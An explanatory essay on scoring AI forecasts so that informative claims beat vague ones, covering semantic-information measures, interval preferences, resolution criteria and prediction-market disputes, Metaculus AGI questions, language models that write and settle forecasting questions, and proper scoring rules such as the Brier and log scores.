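# How to score AI forecasts so that informative claims beat vague and safe ones

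## Why a forecast can be right and say nothing

Forecast evaluation means judging forecasts and forecasters by comparing the forecasts with what later happened. Meteorologists have done it since the nineteenth century. Economists and intelligence analysts do it too, as have, more recently, people who try to predict the course of artificial intelligence. The obvious method, counting how often a forecaster was right, rewards safe predictions. Someone who predicts only what is almost certain to happen will be right nearly every time but will tell listeners almost nothing they didn't already know.

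Here are two forecasts someone could have made in January 2025. The first, the vague claim, is "AI will keep improving." The second, the benchmark claim, is "By 31 December 2025, an AI system will score at least 50% on Humanity's Last Exam." Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for AI systems. It had just come out, and the leading models were getting fewer than one question in ten right.

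A probability is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) that measures how strongly a forecaster expects something. A sensible person in January 2025 might have put 99% on the vague claim and 20% on the benchmark claim. The hit rate is the share of a forecaster's predictions that came true. It ignores how hard the predictions were, so forecasters who stick to vague claims score better.

Calibration is a better measure. It compares stated probabilities with how often things happen, so events that a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Someone who put 20% on the benchmark claim is not poorly calibrated just because it failed. But calibration doesn't penalize safe claims either. A person who puts 99% on each of a hundred claims like "AI will keep improving" is perfectly calibrated if 99 of them come true. The philosopher Kevin Dorst described a cruder trick in a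 discussion of an online essay he wrote with Mandelkern. Suppose an experimenter asks for ten ranges and pays people if nine of them contain the truth. The best strategy is to answer "between zero and infinity" nine times and give one absurd range that is sure to miss.

A safe claim is a prediction that is very likely to count as true whatever happens. Checking a forecast's sharpness, or how concentrated it is, exposes a safe claim such as a range from zero to infinity, because that range has no sharpness. It doesn't expose a vague claim such as "AI will keep improving" made at 99%, which is about as sharp as probabilities get. Comparing the claim with a baseline, the forecast that someone with no special insight would have made, does expose it. In January 2025 nearly everybody expected AI to keep improving, so a forecaster who predicted it at 99% only repeated the baseline. A forecast's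 informativeness is how far it should move a reader who believes it away from what was already expected.

### Content and improbability

The more possibilities a claim excludes, the less probable it is beforehand and the more a listener learns if it is true. "At least 50% by the end of 2025" excludes every outcome in which that score is first reached in 2026 or later. A deadline of 2030 would exclude fewer outcomes and make the claim more probable, and removing the deadline would make it more probable still.

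Karl Popper made this link central to his philosophy of science. In *Logik der Forschung* (1934), he argued that a theory has more content the more it forbids, and that its probability falls as its content rises. Adding a second assertion to a first can't reduce the content or raise the probability. Popper concluded that scientists can't be aiming for high probability as such, since the surest way to get it is to assert very little.

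Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap put numbers on the idea in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952). They listed every state that a simple language can describe and spread a total weight of 1 over the states. The probability of a statement, *m*, is the weight of the states in which it is true. They then defined two measures of what the statement conveys:

- cont = 1 − *m*, the weight of the states that the statement excludes;
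- inf = log₂(1/*m*), in bits, which has the convenience that the values of independent statements add up.

Bar-Hillel and Carnap meant logical probabilities, fixed before any evidence. For forecasts, it makes more sense to use the probabilities an informed reader held at the time. With the probabilities above, the vague claim has a cont of 0.01 and conveys about 0.014 bits. The benchmark claim has a cont of 0.8 and conveys about 2.3 bits, 160 times as many. It would take 160 independent claims at 99%, all of them true, to convey as much, because the chance that all 160 come true is also 20%. The log score, one of the standard formulas for grading probabilities, uses the same logarithm.

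Under these measures, a contradiction has the greatest content because it excludes every state. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this result, reasoning that a contradiction asserts too much to be true. A forecast should therefore earn credit for its content only if it is also true. Irrelevant detail also raises content. "At least 50% by the end of 2025, and rain in London on New Year's Eve" is a bolder claim than the original but no more useful to someone who asked about AI.

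### Forms of the safe claim

Safe claims about AI come in a few recurring forms, and a single sentence can combine several.

- Undefined terms: "AI systems will soon show real understanding." Whatever the systems do, the forecaster can decide afterwards whether that was real understanding.
- No date: "AI will replace most radiologists." This one can come true but can't fail, because on any given day the answer to a critic is "not yet".
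- "Could" in place of a probability: "AI could cause a major blackout by 2030." A forecaster who thinks the chance is 2% and one who thinks it is 90% can both sign that sentence, and neither a blackout nor its absence contradicts it.
- A window too wide to miss: "Human-level AI will arrive between next year and 2200."
- Near certainty: "At least one company will release a new language model next year." The terms are clear enough and there is a deadline. The only trouble is that everybody knew.

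Better wording fixes undefined terms, missing dates and the use of "could". It doesn't help when a forecast gives a wide window or predicts something nearly certain, because such a forecast can already be checked. Judging how informative it is requires comparing it with a baseline.

Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, noted that people with very confident opinions about AI are usually rather vague about them. Skeptics will say that AIs can never reason, but not that an AI will never beat a human at Go. Enthusiasts will say that AIs will be as smart as PhDs, but not that one will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley. Both groups avoid the specific claims that events could prove wrong. Carlini responded with a questionnaire of about 30 items, half asking for the probability of a yes-or-no event and half for a range that the respondent is 90% sure of. He promised to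 email people once a year to show them how their answers were holding up.

### What people want from an estimate

Listeners can prefer a narrow range that misses the correct answer to a wide one that contains it. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three studies in which participants ranked estimates of uncertain quantities in order of preference. For one item in the third study, participants saw two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". They were told that the correct answer was 159 and asked which estimate was better. Ninety percent chose 140–150, although it did not include 159.

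Across the three studies the rankings fitted a model in which a penalty for error and a penalty for width simply add up. Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, give the formula as

L = |t − m| / g + α ln(g)

where t is the true value, m the midpoint of the range, g its width, and α the weight on informativeness, which Yaniv and Foster put at 0.74. Lower is better. The first term measures the error in units of the precision that the speaker claimed, so a miss by 14 is worse for someone who gave a range of 2 than for someone who gave a range of 20. The second term grows with width, but ever more slowly. For the United Nations question, "140–150" gets 14/10 + 0.74 × 2.30, or about 3.1. "50–300" gets 16/250 + 0.74 × 5.52, or about 4.1. The wide range has almost no error relative to its width and loses anyway.

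In an earlier experiment, *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) asked respondents to imagine being a senator who gets quick estimates from two aides and later compares them with the truth. For federal education spending in 1987, one aide answered "$20 to 40 billion" and the other "$18 to 20 billion". The true figure was $22.5 billion. Respondents said which aide they would rather consult in future, and an early version of the model predicted their choices over the whole set of such pairs. On this pair, the 1995 formula favors the second aide, whose range missed the true figure, with a score of 2.3 against 2.6 (lower is better).

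The formula describes what people like, but it would be a poor rule for paying forecasters. Suppose a forecaster knew that the midpoint of their range would be off by exactly e. The width with the lowest loss would then be e/α, about 1.35e, which extends only 0.68e to either side of the midpoint. The forecaster would therefore score best by giving a range they know excludes the true value. Dorst and Mandelkern also raise this objection to the formula.

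If a forecaster doesn't know the error but expects it to follow a bell curve, the same calculation gives a range that contains the truth about 41% of the time. Real people's ranges contain it about as often. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) put 42 general-knowledge questions to groups of University of Chicago students. When students had to give ranges they were 95% sure of, the ranges contained the truth 43% of the time. Another group gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus margin, and their ranges contained it 45% of the time. To reach 95%, the median student in the first group would have had to make every range 17 times wider. Psychologists usually interpret such results as overconfidence. Yaniv and Foster think the results arise, at least in part, because people give the sort of answer that listeners value, whatever percentage the experimenter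 asked for.

Neither estimate came with a confidence level, and without one there is no fact about which did better, or about whether the 90% who preferred "140–150" were mistaken. Suppose both were meant as ranges with a 50% chance of containing the truth, and we draw a bell curve to match each. The narrow estimate then puts about four times as much probability near 159 as the wide one does, so preferring it is sound. If both were meant as 90% ranges, the wide estimate puts more than a thousand times as much probability there as the narrow one.

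### Good guesses

In *Good Guesses* (2021), Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern state the trade-off more exactly. They start with Latif, who has to choose among four law schools. Based on past applicants, the chances are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. People find "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" natural guesses about where he will go. "Not Yale" and "Yale or Stanford" are strange guesses, although "Not Yale", at 62%, is far more likely to be true than "Yale".

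Their explanation is that a guesser maximizes the product

P(p) × J^Q(p)

Here P(p) is the probability that guess p is true, and Q(p) is the share of the possible answers that p rules out. "Yale" rules out three quarters of them, and "Yale or Harvard" rules out half. J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser values being informative. A false guess scores zero. When J is below 1.67, the best guess is "one of those four", which rules out nothing. The best guess is "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" when J is between 1.67 and 2.80, "Yale or Harvard" between 2.80 and 10.25, and "Yale" above 10.25. "Not Yale" is never the best guess, because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" also rules out exactly one school and is more likely to be true, with a probability of 88%.

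In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, Skipper accepts that good guesses balance accuracy against specificity, but argues that this formula for the balance violates some plausible constraints on good guesses, and proposes a different one.

Some of the account applies to forecasts whichever formula is right. Someone who makes a flat prediction may not think it more likely than not. "Yale" is a good guess at 38%, and a pundit who says "the breakthrough will come in 2028" may mean only that 2028 is the likeliest single year. Informativeness also depends on the question. "AI will keep improving" fully answers "Will AI keep improving?" but barely answers "How well will AI systems do on hard exams by December?" Whoever picks the question therefore has a lot of control over how informative the answer looks. If we measure informativeness by counting the answers a claim excludes, a claim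 about rain in London adds nothing to a forecast of exam scores, because it rules out no score.

Dorst and Mandelkern's measure is wrong for grading forecasts in one respect, because it treats "NYU" and "Yale" as equally informative when each rules out three schools. Popper, Bar-Hillel and Carnap would all give more content to "NYU", which has a 12% chance. Dorst and Mandelkern deliberately treat the two alike because hearing a guess is different from learning the truth, and a guess shouldn't change anyone's mind if everyone already knows the odds. That is a fair account of guessing, but a forecaster is supposed to know something the audience doesn't. Someone who said "NYU" with good reason, and was right, deserves more credit than someone who just took "Yale" from the table of odds.

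### What audiences punish and what they let pass

An audience can prefer informative answers and still reward a safe claim if it sounds specific. People in these experiments disliked "50–300", but they could see how wide that range was. "Transformative AI is close" gives no range to judge. It sounds more committed than "between 2028 and 2060" but excludes less.

A forecast can sound more specific without giving more information. In *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, Zhang and Schwarz (2012) found that consumers consider an estimate more precise, and have more confidence in it, when it is given in finer units, even if the quantity is the same, as with "365 days" and "1 year".

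Timing makes this worse because, as Yaniv and Foster point out, listeners reward an estimate for being informative as soon as they hear it, but can reward it for accuracy only once the truth is known. An undated claim never reaches that point, so the speaker is rewarded for being informative without ever being checked for accuracy.

People are likely to judge forecasters more harshly when they commit to a number. Isengildina and Mattos had 39 students put prices on forecast ranges for a stock. Other things equal, the students would pay about $4 more for a range that contained the final price, and about $2.50 less for each extra dollar of width. They therefore valued a hit roughly as much as a range $1.70 narrower. People are harsher still about single numbers. Dietvorst, in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, found that they care more about being exactly right than about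 keeping the expected error small. According to INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds*, satisfaction dropped sharply between a perfect prediction and a slightly wrong one, and much less as the error grew from there. If audiences treat AI forecasts the same way, someone who predicts a score of 50% on an exam and sees 46% would lose nearly as much standing as someone who was far off. Someone who said "AI will keep improving" would lose none, so forecasters who care about their reputation would have a strong reason to be vague.

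The demand for informative answers also leads people to make specific claims they have no basis for. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let respondents choose how precisely to answer factual questions. Respondents who knew little often gave a more precise answer than their confidence warranted, because an answer they were confident in would have been too vague to be worth giving. When "don't know" was an option, they could choose it instead of giving either kind of answer.

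## Resolution criteria: turning a statement into a question with an answer

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true, including the deadline and the evidence to use. Resolving a question means using those rules to settle it as true, false or a number. If that becomes impossible, for instance because a statistics office stops publishing the figure, the question is void and nobody gets a score for it.

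### Six parts and a test

Complete criteria name an object, a measure, a threshold, a deadline, a source of evidence and a rule for unclear cases. The benchmark claim from January 2025, that an AI system would score at least 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of that year, has the first four but lacks a source and a rule for unclear cases. Two people could therefore look at the same results and disagree about whether it came true. For example, they could disagree about whether to count a score reported only by the company that built the system, or a score from a system that searched the web or skipped the questions with pictures.

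Decision analysts check for gaps like these with the clairvoyant test, which imagines someone who knows every fact about the future but can't read the forecaster's mind. A question passes if she could answer it without asking what the forecaster meant. "AI will transform programming" fails because she would have to ask what "AI", "transform" and "programming" mean.

The question must first specify what the claim covers. "Programming" could mean the work of professional developers, or everything anyone does with code, including people who never learned to program and now have an AI build things for them. The public scorecard *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) marks as missed a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The verdict on a claim like that can depend on whether it covers one AI company's code or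 the whole world's. Limiting the claim about programming to professional software developers in the United States makes it narrower, but excludes amateurs, who may be the more important group.

The measure is harder to choose because plausible measures can lead to different answers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to an October 2026 Ars Technica report on a study of AI coding agents. The agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human reviewers couldn't keep up. This would count as a transformation if the measure were the amount of code, but not if it were the amount of finished software.

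"AI will reduce the number of software developers" still fails the test, because the clairvoyant doesn't know how many developers there would have been without AI, even though she knows how many there will be. A version that passes would predict only the number of developers, without mentioning AI.

The threshold and the deadline are easier. "At least 25% fewer in May 2029 than in May 2025" will do, although the line is arbitrary and a fall of 24% would count the same as no fall at all. For a source we can use the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which estimates employment by occupation every May and publishes the figures months later. The question therefore needs one date for the event and another for settling it. That leaves the unclear cases. The bureau might revise its estimate, or split the occupation in two. With a rule for those, the question reads:

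> Will the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' first published estimate of the number of software developers employed in the United States in May 2029 be at least 25% below its estimate for May 2025? (Void if the bureau has published no comparable figure by the end of 2030.)

The clairvoyant could answer that question immediately, and two people who disagree about AI could each give it a probability and later find out who was closer. But the question no longer mentions AI, so a deep recession could lead to a YES. Someone could also firmly believe that "AI will transform programming" and still expect a NO, because cheaper software might lead companies to hire more developers. A NO would therefore be weak evidence against the original claim. Asking several questions, such as on the share of code that AI writes, finished software, and jobs, would capture more of the claim's meaning, though the speaker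 would still have to say which of them mattered.

### Old forecasts that nobody can grade

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy examined how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead had been. It concluded that it could learn very little from the record, partly because so many of the old forecasts were too imprecise to judge.

Some forecasts were specific enough for anybody to check. One from 1972 put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The measured level that year was about 370, so the forecast was wrong. Others were too vague to score so easily. A 1964 forecast was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. That came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another 1964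 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a machine that beats people at chess would count, or one that does well on IQ tests but can do nothing else.

An imprecise forecast can still be graded if every reasonable reading of it is true, or every one is false. But even a precise forecast can be hard to grade if it doesn't name the source that will settle it. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of old long-range forecasts, and the researchers had trouble with some that gave an object, a measure, a threshold and a deadline but no source. One, from 1967, predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The researchers found two sources, which disagreed substantially, and one of them counted people from the age of 15. Another, from 1980, predicted that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by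 2000. The sources covered other years, so the researchers had to guess at the trend.

Open Philanthropy admits that most of the forecasts its own staff make about grants are imprecise too. Staff write them quickly, and the things that matter most to a grant decision are often impossible to state precisely, or would take far too much effort. Forecasters can therefore be vague without being evasive, but either way Open Philanthropy learns less from forecasts it can't grade.

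### Detailed rules or a judge

No list of rules can cover everything that might happen. *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on how to settle forecasts, compares the problem to accounting. American accounting standards try to provide a rule for every case, while international standards rely more on accountants to apply general principles, such as consistency and honest disclosure. The essay gives two reasons to prefer rules: we may not trust the people who would apply the principles, and we may need to know in advance what they will decide. A camera can enforce a rule such as a speed limit, but not a principle such as a ban on "unsafe driving".

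Forecasters usually want rules so that they know exactly what they are betting on. Their readers care more about whether the answer tells them what they wanted to know, and following the rules doesn't guarantee that. For example, a question meant to predict how many people caught COVID-19 in early 2020 could turn into a question about how fast governments rolled out tests.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have produced many disputes over how questions resolve. A contract's price works as a probability, and traders lose money when a question resolves in a way they didn't expect. Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday* (2026) collects disputes from the two largest markets, Kalshi and Polymarket. At Kalshi, a staff member decides whether events meet the criteria. Polymarket relies on a vote among owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who stake coins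 on their votes. The losing side forfeits its coins to the winners, so everyone tries to vote as the others will, and the true answer is usually the easiest to agree on.

Resolution rules produced the wrong answer about Myrnohrad, a small Ukrainian town. Polymarket's criteria for whether Russia would capture it named the maps of the Institute for the Study of War as the evidence. Hours before the question resolved, the institute's map changed to show, falsely, that Russia held the town. Polymarket resolved the question YES, the Russian advance disappeared from the map, and the institute dismissed a staff member. A judge allowed to consider other evidence would have said NO. Kalshi had a milder failure with a question about the size of the audience for the 2025 Oscars. Its rule was to settle the question once a major news source had published a figure. The *New York Times* published one within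 minutes and a higher one the next day, and Kalshi kept the first figure, which was wrong, because of that rule.

Judges fail in other ways. A pundit who predicts "increased Chinese aggression this year" and then grades the prediction will give it a high mark whatever China does. A vote can also go wrong. In March 2025, some Polymarket traders stood to win if Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States. They chose a time when the company's staff were away and few people were voting, and pressed voters to choose YES. With two minutes left, an employee recommended NO. Because it was too late to change the result, Polymarket switched its recommendation to YES, and 99% of the vote went to YES. Sometimes honest judges can't agree. Traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. He appeared in a jacket that may or may not have counted as a suit,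 and the voters changed sides several times before settling on NO.

*Systematizing Epistemics* proposed, in a reply to readers, that intent should decide when the wording is ambiguous but shouldn't override clear wording. One reader answered that forecasters disagree about which wording is clear, and cited a question that its writer and one forecaster found unambiguous but another forecaster did not. That seems right, so somebody has to decide whether the wording is clear before anyone can apply the proposal. The essay's more useful advice is to choose the final judge before anyone forecasts and to write down what the question is for. It also suggests naming "the best published estimate" as the evidence instead of a particular source, which may have closed down by the time the question resolves. For the question about software developers, that would mean using the bureau's figure if there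 is one and otherwise the best comparable estimate, chosen by a named person.

The longer a question stays open, the more likely it is that events will fall outside its resolution criteria, leaving more to the judge's discretion. Questions about when human-level AI will arrive can stay open for decades.

### Precise criteria that miss the concept

In January 2026 American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, and the US government announced that it would run the country. Polymarket's question on whether the United States would invade Venezuela still resolved NO, because its criteria defined an invasion as "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". People who had read only the headline would have misunderstood which event the price referred to.

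The best-known AI question has the same trouble. Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts into one. There, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date of the first single, unified system that could do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test (in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation) of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, an award in an annual chatbot contest;
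- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to;
- score at or above the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, and explore all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play.

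When he wrote this list, it was a reasonable stand-in for general ability, since no system came close to doing all four. AI companies have since built systems that do far harder things, but have had little reason to train one on an old video game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February that only the Atari game was left, crediting GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay by someone who tried out an AI agent on games, also says that everything but the game was passed long ago, and that the question seems resolved "in spirit" since 2020.

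Mollick's list doesn't meet the criteria as written. It names three different systems, and the question requires one, although a newer model could presumably do all three tasks. GPT-3 scored under 80% on WinoGrande, well below the threshold. Almost every modern model must have trained on at least ten SAT exams, which is more than the criteria allow, and companies don't publish enough about their data for anyone to check. The criteria also rely on the Loebner contest, which no longer takes place. Even a very capable chatbot, if trained to refuse dangerous requests, would be identifiable to any judge who asked how to make a chemical weapon.

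The question was still open on Metaculus in late October 2026. The table shows how the community's median date has moved for this question and for a companion question about a stronger "general AI", with the middle half of each forecast in brackets.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
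| Metaculus, June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

The October 2026 figures for both questions are unchanged since July, which is why the range for weakly general AI begins at a date already past. The forecasts had moved more before July. The Decoder reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years sooner than the community had expected in early 2020. By August 2025, Metaculus showed April 2027. The question was still open after January 2026.

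The median forecast for weakly general AI slipped from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, but this is not a sign that AI had slowed down. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists recent forecasting failures, including the 5% chance that top forecasters gave that summer to AI solving a Millennium Problem (a famous mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize) within the year. The median may have slipped simply because more forecasters noticed the Atari game. It is also unclear how many of them forecast the four criteria and how many just give a date for whatever they mean by AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as a person in every area).

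Metaculus's stronger AGI question is too strict in some ways and too lax in others. It requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it, score highly on tests of expert knowledge and programming, and control a robot well enough to assemble a model car. A system that could do every office job would fail if it couldn't assemble the car, while one that met every criterion might still be unable to work on a project for a month. In April 2026, the handful of traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance that it was too weak at 76%.

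### Letting experts decide

Leaving the concept to people's judgment avoids the Atari problem. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was a market on Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money. It started from Metaculus's question but would resolve YES if weak AGI had arrived and "industry experts" agreed that it had. The creator conceded that a majority of industry experts was a vague measure and promised to use common sense. They also said they expected AI to reach weak AGI by then but were betting on NO because they doubted the experts would recognize it.

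In March 2025 this market stood at 29%. That number combines the chance that AI would be good enough, the chance that experts would say so, and a guess about how the creator would count experts. One trader objected that asking the industry was like asking car salesmen how good the car is. Another asked what would happen if nobody ever ran the Turing test but some experts thought a system would pass it, which even the clairvoyant would have needed to know to answer the question.

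The person judging a question can also leave before it resolves. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* hadn't found criteria they liked and planned to follow the general consensus on what AGI means. They have since left, so the site's moderators will decide. When someone asked why the price had dropped, one trader suggested that people had realized the moderators would be more conservative. If so, the forecast fell because the judge changed, not because of news about AI. By February 2026, the forecast was at 5%.

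Standards can change even if the judge stays the same. *Will we have an AGI as smart as a "generally educated human" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve by a poll of users. One trader predicted that the AI of late 2025 would be something people would have called AGI when the trader wrote, but that by late 2025 they would say it wasn't "true AGI". A list of tasks written in advance protects against this. *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?* had such a list, and was to resolve once a single AI could do more than five of the tasks without much coaxing. Its creator resolved it YES in November 2025. The creator both chose the tasks and judged the result, but the list at least kept the standard fixed.

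Some questions avoid defining AGI by asking only whether a company announces it, which makes them easy to settle. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, for example, resolved NO. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* requires a company to say outright that it has achieved AGI, and doesn't count "AGI-like" or "near-AGI". It has stood at 64% for an announcement before 2029. In May 2026 Manifold's *Will AI be officially recognized as 'AGI'*, which requires both an announcement by a major lab and a consensus of independent experts before 2028, stood at 12%. The extra year accounts for some of the gap, but independent experts are also harder to satisfy, whereas a company can announce AGI whenever it suits its marketing.

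For comparing forecasters, Metaculus's four criteria are still better than a promise to consult experts, because everyone is forecasting the same thing. But quoting the resulting date as the date of AGI is a mistake.

### Questions that language models write and settle

Writing and checking resolution criteria is tedious for people. *Mantic Monday* relays a proposal to have language models write the criteria, since they can list pages of edge cases. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had models both write the questions and resolve them.

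The researchers began with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. An AI agent with web access read each one and proposed up to seven rough questions, and another agent added exact criteria. Web access mattered because earlier versions without it had written questions about events that organizers had already postponed, and had invented sources. Further agents then rated each question for quality, for ambiguity and for whether an AI could settle it later. The researchers kept only questions with the top rating on all three and removed duplicates, which cut the set from 14,073 questions to 1,499. All were due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

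In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 decided those. An expert forecaster then settled a random 100 questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each. Three of the 100 should have been void, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection and two because the source named in the criteria didn't publish the figure. The models had settled four of the 100 wrongly. They gave the wrong answer to two and failed to void the other two.

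From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions need voiding and that the models resolve 4.9% incorrectly. They compare the voiding rate with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. With only 100 questions checked, the true voiding rate could plausibly lie between 1.1% and 8.4%, so the models' advantage is uncertain. The comparison also favors the models because their questions ran for less than three months, so sources had little time to disappear.

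The models were much worse at recognizing a void question than at writing a sound one. They voided 5 of the 1,499 questions, but should have voided nearly 60 if about 3.9% were void. All five came from the tiebreaker, and the Gemini agents alone would have voided none. One question was whether a US government department had listed certain grants on its website within a given period. Gemini looked at the current page, found an update date inside the period and gave an answer. Opus either found archived copies of the page or recognized that nobody could verify the answer.

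The models also had trouble establishing that something hadn't happened. A US attack on Greenland would be widely reported, so a lack of news is good evidence that there wasn't one. But a lack of news proves little about whether the US Treasury has added at least five people or entities to a sanctions list under particular orders. Someone has to search the list to answer that question, which the Gemini agents got wrong.

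Clear criteria also didn't guarantee a question worth asking. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and 16.8% as trivial or uninteresting. The researchers sorted the questions into twelve topics, none of which was AI. None of the questions ran long enough to have the problems of one like Metaculus's, whose criteria have stayed the same for almost seven years while the technology has changed.

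## What proper scoring rules reward

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability once the question has resolved. Two are in common use. If x is the probability that a forecaster gave to YES, and y is 1 when the answer is YES and 0 when it is NO, then:

- the Brier score is (x − y)². It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better;
- the log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is x after a YES and 1 − x after a NO. It is never above 0, and higher is better. With base 2 it comes in bits.

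Of the two forecasts from January 2025, the benchmark claim failed, so someone who gave it a 20% chance gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a log score of log₂ 0.8, or −0.32 bits. Someone who gave "AI will keep improving" a 99% chance gets 0.0001 and −0.014 bits. The second person scores far better under both rules, so scoring probabilities doesn't by itself stop safe claims from winning. But under these rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe, and among people who answer the same questions, those who know more tend to score better.

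The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), he was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't game. The log score goes back to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open now uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score.

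### Why not score the probability given to the truth?

A scoring rule that drops the square and the logarithm, and simply gives forecasters the probability they put on whatever happened, can reward them for overstating their confidence. Neyman (2024) gives an example in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. Skylar thinks tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. If she reports these probabilities, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she says she is certain of sun, her expected score is 0.70.

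On a yes-or-no question, someone who believes p and reports x expects

px + (1 − p)(1 − x) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)x

This is a straight line in x, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 100% if they think YES is more likely than not, and 0% if they think it is less likely. A forecaster who honestly gave the benchmark claim 20% would have scored better, on average, by reporting 0%.

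A scoring rule is proper if nobody can improve their expected score by stating something other than their true belief. It is strictly proper if every other statement makes the expected score worse. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. The expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when x = p. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of someone who believes an event has a 60% chance. Under the Brier score, reporting 60% carries an expected penalty of 0.24, and reporting 65% raises it by only 0.0025, to 0.2425.

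Under the log score, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports x has an expected score of p log x + (1 − p) log(1 − x). The slope of this expected score in x is proportional to p/x − (1 − p)/(1 − x), which is positive when x is below p, zero at p and negative above it. The expected score is therefore highest when the forecaster reports their true belief.

Improper scores can look reasonable enough for scientists to adopt them. Seismologists have ranked earthquake models with a "parimutuel gambling score", which treats each model as a gambler betting against the others. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) proved that this score is improper in general. Even a model that gives the true probabilities can lose on average, and the direction of the bias depends on which other models take part.

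Proper rules also penalize probabilities that contradict each other. Suppose someone gives 60% to an AI system passing an exam by 2027 and 50% to one passing it by 2028. The second event includes the first, so it can't be less likely. Giving 55% to both lowers the total Brier score whether a system passes by 2027, passes during 2028 or doesn't pass by then. Predd and colleagues prove that, under every strictly proper and continuous rule, each inconsistent set of probabilities has a consistent set that scores better whatever happens.

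### The convex curve behind every proper rule

There are infinitely many proper rules, and they all have the same structure. It can be seen in G(p), the expected score of someone who believes p and reports it, with the Brier score negated so that higher is better. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p). For the log score, G(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). Both curves are lowest at 50% and highest at 0% and 100%, and both are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never goes below it.

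John McCarthy, the computer scientist who designed the programming language Lisp, characterized proper rules in these terms in 1956, and the statistician Leonard Savage developed the idea in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a rigorous version. Apart from some technical conditions, every proper rule comes from a convex curve G, and every convex curve gives a proper rule. To get the scores for a report x, draw the tangent to the curve at x. The height of the tangent at p = 1 is the score after a YES, and its height at p = 0 is the score after a NO:

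S(x, YES) = G(x) + (1 − x)G′(x)

S(x, NO) = G(x) − xG′(x)

With G(x) = x² − x, the slope G′(x) is 2x − 1, and the formulas give −(1 − x)² and −x², which is the Brier score again.

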